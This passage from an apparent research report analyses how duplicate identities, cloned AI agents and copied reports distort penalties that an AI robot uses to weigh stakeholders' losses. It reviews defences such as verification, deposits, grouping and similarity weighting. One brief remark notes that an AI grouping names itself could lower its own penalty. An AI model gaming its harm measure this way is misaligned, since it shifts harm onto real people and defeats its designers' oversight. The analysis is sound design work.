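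The organiser starts from some accounts that certainly belong to real people. It then excludes every account that it could cut off from these trusted ones by removing at most $m$ others, where $m$ is the largest number of people who might plausibly conspire. Two conspirators can link their false accounts to both of their real ones, so $m$ must be at least 2 to stop them. The organiser needs trusted accounts because a cheat could build a false network as large and complicated as the real one, and the organiser could not tell the two apart by their shape.

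One round of exclusions isn't enough, because an excluded account can still provide a second route through the network that stops the organiser from cutting off an account the cheat wants to keep. The organiser therefore deletes the excluded accounts and repeats the test on the rest until nothing changes. If there are no trusted accounts at first, the organiser can check a few people's identities. An efficient algorithm finds the smallest set of accounts whose verification would vouch for all the others.

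The test can wrongly exclude people with few connections. Suppose the residents' links are on file and Ben is trusted. Ana knows Ben and Chen, while her second record has a link only to her, so the test rightly excludes it. But Dev has just moved in and has met only Ana, so his record looks exactly like her duplicate. In practice, these methods tend to find the community around the trusted accounts, and a real group that mixes little with that community can look like a set of fakes. If a stakeholder penalty excluded such a group, the robot could harm the group's members without being penalized.

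A milder approach keeps every account but adjusts how much each one counts. *False-name-proof recommendations in social networks* (Brill, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) requires that one user's false accounts never reduce the weight of other users. No method that meets this condition is best for every network. The paper's method, LEGIT+, is the best for small networks and did well against two simpler methods on real data, including large networks.

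### Borrowed papers, missing papers and software

Identity checks don't stop people from using somebody else's identity. Todo, Mouri and colleagues (2012), in *False-name-proofness in Online Mechanisms*, argue that asking for a credit card or social security number raises the cost of extra names only slightly, because people can ask family, friends or employers to bid for them. They describe this as a limited kind of collusion, with people who had no interest in taking part but agree to help for a small payment. Partial verification doesn't prevent people from using someone else's identity with permission, which Conitzer and Yokoo call collusion, or without it, which they call identity theft.

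A stakeholder register has some protection against this because its administrators can ask for evidence of a loss as well as proof of identity. Ana's cousin has a passport but doesn't sleep in the building. If the register relies on complaint forms, though, the cousin can falsely claim to sleep there.

Real people can also fail a check. Somebody who sublets a room informally may have no document with that address, and somebody without immigration papers may prefer not to answer. Conitzer and Yokoo note that internet users generally hate giving out identifying information because they fear identity theft or want to stay anonymous. A person who doesn't answer loses a ballot in a vote, but under a stakeholder penalty their losses stop counting, possibly for years. The designer therefore has to decide how many real people can acceptably be left out for each duplicate removed.

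Other checks have weaknesses too. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be high, because many people may share one address. Researchers have tried to design a memory test that a person can pass only once, because on a second attempt they would confuse the answers with those from the first. As of 2010, the results with human subjects were far too unreliable for practical use. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, do not stop a person from opening several accounts by hand, and AI systems can now solve many of these puzzles.

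A designer who can limit extra names but not prevent them can still estimate how far to trust a result. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner et al.) treats the number of identities each voter holds as random, with a distribution that depends on the method of limiting names. The paper gives a criterion for comparing these distributions and a statistical test of whether an election's outcome is correct.

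Proof of personhood aims to give each person exactly one credential without necessarily revealing who they are. According to *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), nobody has yet adopted it on a large scale. Related projects link accounts to evidence from elsewhere. Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, accepts online activity, biometrics and vouching by other users, and the proposed voting system SmartPhoneDemocracy relies on the European Commission's digital identity wallet.

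None of this carries over to software agents, because one person can run many copies of the same AI agent, and proof that a unique human exists doesn't show how many agents that human runs. Technical standards for agents are at an early stage. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents are final. They think weaker safeguards, such as reputation or economic bonds, may be enough for agents in low-risk roles.

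One such bond would be a refundable deposit for each agent, but its owner loses only the interest. If an operator could otherwise earn 5% a year, locking up $100 for a month costs about 42 cents. The number of names an operator can hold also depends on wealth, so one with $10,000 can hold 100. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna similarly object that rules that pay people according to the money they lock up favour the rich, and that people can borrow. Combining deposits with checks makes names more expensive. If a checker catches one duplicate in ten and the owner forfeits the $100, each extra name costs $10 on average, plus the interest. Somebody with $60 at stake would then hold at most six names, instead of more than a hundred when the deposit is always refundable.

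## Grouping names by who stands behind them

Prices discourage people from opening extra names, and identity checks remove some names before the count. A designer can also let every name in, group the ones that belong together, and count each group once. If the robot's software identifies two records in the register as Ana's, it can treat them as one resident, so the duplicate has no effect. This works only as well as the software groups the records.

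### The quotient method

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* takes this approach to dividing credit among suppliers of AI training data. Burnat and Davidson's method works as follows:

1. Compare the submitted items and link any two that look like the same item. The evidence can be a similarity score, a source record or a licence.
2. Put all items that are connected by links, directly or through other items, into one group.
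3. Replace each group with a standard representative, such as a single copy, so that ten copies add no more to the model than one.
4. Divide the credit among the groups, using the Shapley value or a similar rule.
5. Divide each group's credit among the names in it.

Extra names provably gain nothing under two conditions. First, the manipulation must leave the groups and their representatives unchanged, so every copy must be in the same group as its original. Second, the controller's names must together receive the same share of each group's credit as a single name would have. Dividing a group's credit equally among its names fails the second condition whenever the group contains more than one supplier. If a cheat shares a group with one honest supplier and adds a second name, the cheat's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

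When the conditions hold only roughly, the cheat's gain is at most the sum of four errors:

- the extra share that the cheat's names take inside a group
- the credit that goes to new groups, which appear when altered copies escape the grouping
- the change that the manipulation causes in the value of the original groups
- the error in estimating those values

Burnat and Davidson tested the method with eight suppliers, each with 60 examples. When one supplier spread its data and some copies over several names, it earned 1.74 times as much under the plain Shapley value as it would have earned honestly. Grouping cut this to 0.96 times.

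A supplier that divided its dataset among three names with no overlap received 1.60 times the honest amount without grouping and 1.61 times with it. Comparing the items finds no links between the names, because items divided this way look no more alike than items from unrelated suppliers. The ratio fell to 1.00 only when Burnat and Davidson gave the method the true owner of every item. Without that information, they say, a designer needs evidence about the accounts, such as linked logins, licence records or identity checks.

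### From credit to losses

In a stakeholder penalty, the designer would count one loss per group and add these losses together. Suppose the software has correctly grouped two of Ana's records. If both records describe the same loss, the designer should count only the larger amount. If each describes a different part of her loss, the designer should add the amounts. So the designer has to know what each record describes as well as whose it is.

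A register could label each record with a kind of harm from a fixed list, such as lost sleep or lost work. The penalty would then add up the largest loss under each label. Two copies of Ana's lost sleep would count once, while her lost sleep and lost work would both count. The list has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise Ana could file "disturbed rest" as well as "lost sleep" and have the same harm counted twice.

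### How alike is alike enough?

The usable similarity threshold depends on the material. Burnat and Davidson scored similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. For one set of photographs, thresholds of 0.90 or higher removed the gain from near-copies. For news articles, thresholds of 0.90 or lower removed it, while 0.95 or higher left the cheat with 1.78 times the honest amount. They also estimated the usable range beforehand by simulating how often a threshold would put different suppliers in one group. For a second set of photographs, held out for this test, the estimate was 0.78 or higher. The defence failed at 0.75 and worked at 0.80 and above.

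Loose thresholds are dangerous because links form chains. Suppose ten residents lose 4.0, 4.1 and so on up to 4.9, and the software links any two losses that differ by no more than 0.1. Each resident is linked to the next, so all ten end up in one group. The penalty then counts a single loss of 4.9, when the true total is 44.5.

In Burnat and Davidson's tests, wrong links also did more harm than missed ones. With equal division inside groups and a 40% rate of wrong links, the cheat received 2.46 times the honest amount, more than with no defence. Missed links alone raised the figure to only 1.13. Dividing credit by the number of distinct items each name supplied cut the effect of wrong links by more than half.

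### Reports that look the same

Better similarity scores would not remove the underlying problem. Bara proved that, in general, reports alone are not enough to tell whether agreement comes from copying or from independent sources. Suppose two reports both answer yes, and each source is right 70% of the time. The chance that yes is correct is 70% if the second report is a copy, and about 84.5% if the sources are independent. The reports look identical in both cases, so any rule that gives them a single probability must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one case.

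The drop reported earlier, from 94.0% to 26.3%, in how often a pooled estimate's range contained the truth comes from Bara's tests, which made more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read invented memos about a company's finances and estimated its revenue. On the same reports, which all came from one memo, a method that accounted for the shared memo kept the rate between 85.0% and 94.0%. Also accounting for the model's tendency to repeat its own mistakes raised the rate to between 94.0% and 95.3%. When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, treating them as independent was correct and worked as well as tracking the memos.

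In a further experiment on likeness, Bara collected four reports for each of 200 invented companies, then replaced their explanatory text but kept the estimates, so that some reports from a single memo read differently and some from four separate memos read alike. Software that grouped reports by their wording found about 1.4 more groups when the texts differed in style, but only 0.04 more when the number of memos rose from one to four. It merged 62% of the pairs that came from different memos but read alike, and separated 85% of the pairs that came from one memo but read differently. At every threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

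The rewording was deliberately artificial, and Bara used only one model and one type of document, so the experiment can't show how often such confusion happens in practice. It does show how easily somebody could cause it. Ana could have a language model write twenty complaints about the drill in twenty styles, while twenty neighbours who filled in the landlord's template would send nearly identical ones.

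### A thousand villagers and one river

A repeated report adds no evidence, but another person's loss adds to the total. This difference can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. A robot can build a canal along one of two routes. One route drains a river, and the thousand villagers who fish there lose 4 each. The other ruins a single farm, and its owner loses 10. The villagers all send the same letter.

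The thousandth letter adds almost no evidence that the river will run dry, but it does add another loss of 4. Software that removes redundant evidence would leave one complaint with a loss of 4. The robot would then compare 4 with 10 and drain the river, causing a total loss of 4,000.

A designer therefore needs separate records for judging how likely a harm is and how many people would suffer it. Records of where each report came from help the AI judge likelihood, but to count the people affected it needs evidence about them, such as addresses or leases. Bara points out that source records can mislead even about likelihood, because two sources recorded as having separate origins can share an unrecorded cause, and people who benefit from appearing independent may falsify the records.

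### The cost of a wrong merge

The villagers' case is extreme, but the same reasoning gives a general limit on the harm from imperfect grouping. This limit, derived here, extends the earlier bound for a sum of losses when each person can have up to $k$ names.

Suppose every record shows one person's full loss, the register has no invented people, and all acts earn the same task reward. The software may mistakenly put up to $m$ different people in one group, and may mistakenly split one person's records across as many as $k$ groups. Each group counts once, at the largest loss in it. Let $T(a)$ be the true total loss from act $a$, and $G(a)$ the total over groups.

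1. The largest loss in a group is no more than the sum of its members' losses, and each person belongs to at most $k$ groups. So $G(a) \le k\,T(a)$.
2. The members' losses add up to at most $m$ times the largest of them, and each person belongs to at least one group. So $T(a) \le m\,G(a)$.
3. The robot picks the act $a^*$ with the smallest $G$. For any other act $b$,

$$T(a^*) \le m\,G(a^*) \le m\,G(b) \le k\,m\,T(b)$$

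The chosen act can therefore do up to $km$ times as much harm as the best one, and the ratio can come close to this limit. Suppose night work would do 6 units of harm to Ana, and the software fails to group three of her records, so it counts her three times. Day work would do 17 units of harm to each of four other residents, whom the software has merged into one. The robot compares 18 with 17 and drills by day, causing 68 units of harm instead of 6. That is over 11 times as much, and the limit here is 12.

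In a building where nobody can get more than four names, the earlier bound without grouping is four times the necessary harm. Software that left each person with at most two groups but sometimes merged three residents into one would raise the bound to six times. Grouping is more useful on a platform where one person can open thousands of accounts. If it left each person with at most two groups and merged up to ten people into one, the bound would be 20 times the necessary harm.

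Merging does less damage when it affects everybody equally. If the software merged every couple in the building, and both partners always lost the same amount, every penalty would halve and the robot would still choose the same hours. But people who live beside the same river or fill in the same form are much more likely to look alike to the software, so its mistakes fall mostly on certain communities.

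A designer can limit the harm from wrong merges by treating similarity as a reason to ask for proof of identity and merging only the names that fail to provide it. The AI should not group the names itself, since each wrong merge lowers its penalty.

### Weighting instead of merging

Some of these problems come from having to classify two records as either the same or different. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) avoids this decision by giving each item a weight that falls as similar items appear. The weights must satisfy four principles: every item has a positive weight, items in equivalent positions have equal weights, small changes to the items change the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy of one item leaves the weights of distant items almost unchanged.

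That paper covered items that can be placed in ordinary geometric space. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend the idea to any measure of distance, with posts in a news feed as the main example. In the simplest version, the software considers every distance up to a cutoff. At each distance, it links all posts that are at least that close to each other and groups those with exactly the same links. It gives each group equal weight and divides that weight equally among the group's members. It then averages each post's weight over all the distances.

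Under equal weights, someone who posts enough variants of a message can take over nearly the whole feed. With these weights, their share is capped however many variants they post. The cap depends on how much weight the nearby posts already had and how far apart the variants are, so an attacker can get past it only by writing posts that really differ. In a small simulated feed, 20 variants of one post took nearly half the space under equal weights. Under these weights, they took about as much as a few independent posts.

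The simulation also included six similar posts from independent users, and these lost weight too. Berriaud and colleagues consider this unavoidable. If the distance measure can't distinguish genuine agreement from a campaign, any protection against repetition will reduce the weight of both.

The method makes this mistake even in the apartment building when it is applied to losses. Suppose the software compares residents by what they lose from each act, with a cutoff small enough to keep Ana apart from the others. Ben and Chen have identical losses, so they share one group. Ana gets a weight of 1/2, and Ben and Chen get 1/4 each. Night work scores 3 and day work scores 2, so the robot drills by day although nobody has cheated.

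On the other hand, these weights are much harder to dilute than a plain average. Adding nine unaffected residents cut the plain average for night work from 2 to 0.5, but it lowers the similarity-weighted score only from 3 to 2. The nine form a single group, so adding a thousand more would not lower the score further.

### Copies of voters and copies of options

Papers on "clones" often concern duplicate options rather than duplicate voters. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies RLHF, which trains a model on people's comparisons of answers. The annotators are like voters and the answers are like options on a ballot. The clones are near-identical answers, such as two texts that differ by one synonym.

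"Clone-Robust AI Alignment" shows that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can noticeably change the reward that the standard algorithm learns from human preferences. The paper proposes an algorithm that gives less weight to answers that resemble others, and proves that near-copies then have only a small effect. In a test with answers to a single prompt, where language models acted as annotators, adding cloned answers changed the standard algorithm's results much more than the new algorithm's.

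The algorithm has no information about who made each comparison, so weighting the answers can't reduce the influence of somebody with several accounts.

A stakeholder penalty has the opposite weakness, since it changes when people are copied but usually not when options are. If a planner lists "night, starting at ten" and "night, starting at five past ten" as separate options, the losses under each stay the same, and the robot still picks the option with the smallest penalty. Copied options matter only when the rule involves chance. A lottery between day and night gives night a 1 in 2 chance, and adding a second version of night work raises that to 2 in 3.

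### When the copies are real

Grouping makes sense when several records describe one person. It is less clear what to count with AI agents, because a copy may be a separate running program. The choice makes a large difference for Moltbook, which, as noted earlier, had about 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives these figures and describes how the company's researchers found the site's database open to anyone in January 2026.

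Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and the site didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the site's own count had passed 1.6 million. Even the 17,000 is a count of names, since it refers to accounts with e-mail addresses and social media handles, and one person may have had several.

Suppose a robot must choose between an act that causes a loss of 1 to each of the site's 1.5 million agents and an act that causes a loss of 50 to each of their 17,000 owners. If the robot counts every agent, the total losses are 1.5 million and 850,000, so it picks the act that harms the owners. If it counts each owner's agents together as one stakeholder with a loss of 1, the totals are 17,000 and 850,000, so it picks the act that harms the agents.

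Counting bodies works well for humans because bodies are hard to fake and almost nobody disputes that each living person counts once. Software has no equivalent, since one server can run many copies of an agent and a single agent can run across several servers.

Counting controllers removes the reward for opening extra accounts. It suits agents that are only tools, because what happens to them matters only through their owner's losses. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a technical basis for it, in which each agent would carry a cryptographic identity, a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour and a link to a human who answers for its actions. They argue that agents need this because anyone can copy them at machine speed and thousands of agents with the same structure are hard to tell apart.

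But the person responsible for a name may not be the one whose loss it represents. If a mother registers herself and her three children, she controls all four names, but the drilling wakes four people. If AI agents have interests of their own, counting only their owner makes the same mistake as counting only the mother.

Counting running copies avoids that mistake. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take seriously the possibility that machine minds matter morally. Since software is quick and cheap to copy, such minds could soon outnumber humans, and their combined claims could exceed ours. They write that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. They think ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and respecting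 them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. They also argue that for a mind running on fast hardware, benefits such as a longer life should be measured by the time the mind experiences. If so, an owner could increase an agent's weight by running it faster, without copying it.

The commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper conflates one mind that has a stronger claim than any human with many minds whose claims are stronger only in total. Whether this difference affects a penalty depends on how the penalty aggregates losses. If it sums them, a million copies that lose 1 each count as much as one mind that loses a million. If it takes the largest loss, the copies count no more than a single copy.

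The false-name theorems help little if each copy is a stakeholder. An owner who starts a thousand copies has then added a thousand real stakeholders and used no false names. But the owner still decides how many copies there are, and can choose that number to influence the robot.

### A fission appointment

Philosophers met this problem in thought experiments about fission, in which one person splits into several. Some, including David Lewis, hold that if a person will later split in two, two people shared one body all along, a view called multiple occupancy. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan examine the consequences of combining this view with the aim of maximising total well-being.

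Six people are about to share a pie. A sixth of the pie gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. Equal shares give the most total enjoyment. Now suppose one of the six has an appointment next week to be split into a hundred people. On the multiple occupancy view, those hundred people already share one body. If that body gets the whole pie, the other five people lose 160 units in total, but each of the hundred gains 31, for a total of 3,100. So that body gets the whole pie, even though the pie will be long forgotten by the time of the split.

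The same reasoning would make a stakeholder penalty easy to exploit. Suppose an agent that counts as a stakeholder would lose 1 if the robot took its server offline tonight, and its owner has scheduled a hundred copies for next week. If the penalty counts the scheduled copies as already sharing the program tonight, the loss is 100. The owner could schedule the copying, wait for the robot to choose another server, and then cancel it. There would have been only one agent all along, but the robot would already have acted on the forecast.

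Lewis counts people who share a body at a given time as one for that time, which gives the ordinary answer of six people at the table. Briggs and Nolan doubt that this way of counting can serve as a basis for ethics, because somebody who wants to improve the world should care about all times, not just one. They find it more promising to add up the well-being of person-stages, the successive temporal parts of a person. Before the split, the hundred share a single stage, which counts once, so tonight's loss to the agent is 1, whatever its owner has booked.

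This approach conflicts with the view of some philosophers that a life that improves from misery to contentment is better than the same life in reverse, although the stages match. Briggs and Nolan suggest that this intuition may be mistaken, or that how well a stage goes may depend partly on the stages connected with it. A defender of total well-being could accept the result of the pie case and insist that every person counts, whether or not they share a body. People once found it strange to give equal weight to slaves or foreigners, and they were wrong. Noonan, in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, rejects Jacob Ross's argument that such cases cannot be accommodated without giving up basic ethical intuitions.

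Counting stages removes the advantage of promising to make copies, but not of actually making them. Schwitzgebel's *New in Draft* describes "fission-fusion monsters", future AI persons who can divide and merge at will, as a challenge to ethics. An agent could divide into a hundred just before the robot records losses and merge again afterwards. If the penalty counts stakeholders at that moment, the agent counts a hundred times. If it adds up losses over the time each copy runs, a hundred copies that exist for one hour count for a hundred hours, about as much as one copy over four days. The owner still gains something, but has to pay for the computing time.

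Real splitting also raises the question of whether making more people can compensate for making each of them worse off. In another of Briggs and Nolan's cases, a patient with a week to live can go through a machine that splits people but leaves them in pain. Each resulting person is slightly more than half as well off as the patient would have been without the split. The total rises, so an ethics committee that maximises the total should order the procedure, and then order it again for each resulting person. A penalty that counts only losses gives the opposite answer if the designer compares each resulting person with the patient who didn't split. Suppose the week would be worth 10 to the patient without a split, and 6 to each of the two people after one. The total rises from 10 to 12, but each person counts as having lost 4, so the penalty is 8.

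### When the designer cannot decide

A designer may have to set a penalty before anyone knows whether an agent's copies are separate stakeholders. Suppose every owner has 88 agents, and harming them causes a loss of 1 if they count as one stakeholder and 88 if they count separately. Either count could be wrong by a factor of 88. By the earlier argument about merging, the robot could do up to 88 times as much harm as necessary.

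A weight between 1 and 88 reduces the worst case. If the designer counts each owner's group as $\sqrt{88}$, or about 9.4, the weight is 9.4 times too high on one view and 9.4 times too low on the other, so the robot does at most 9.4 times as much harm as necessary on either. This calculation is new to this report, and it treats the two views as equally serious, which many people would dispute. An owner can still gain by copying agents, since doubling their number raises the group's weight by 41%.
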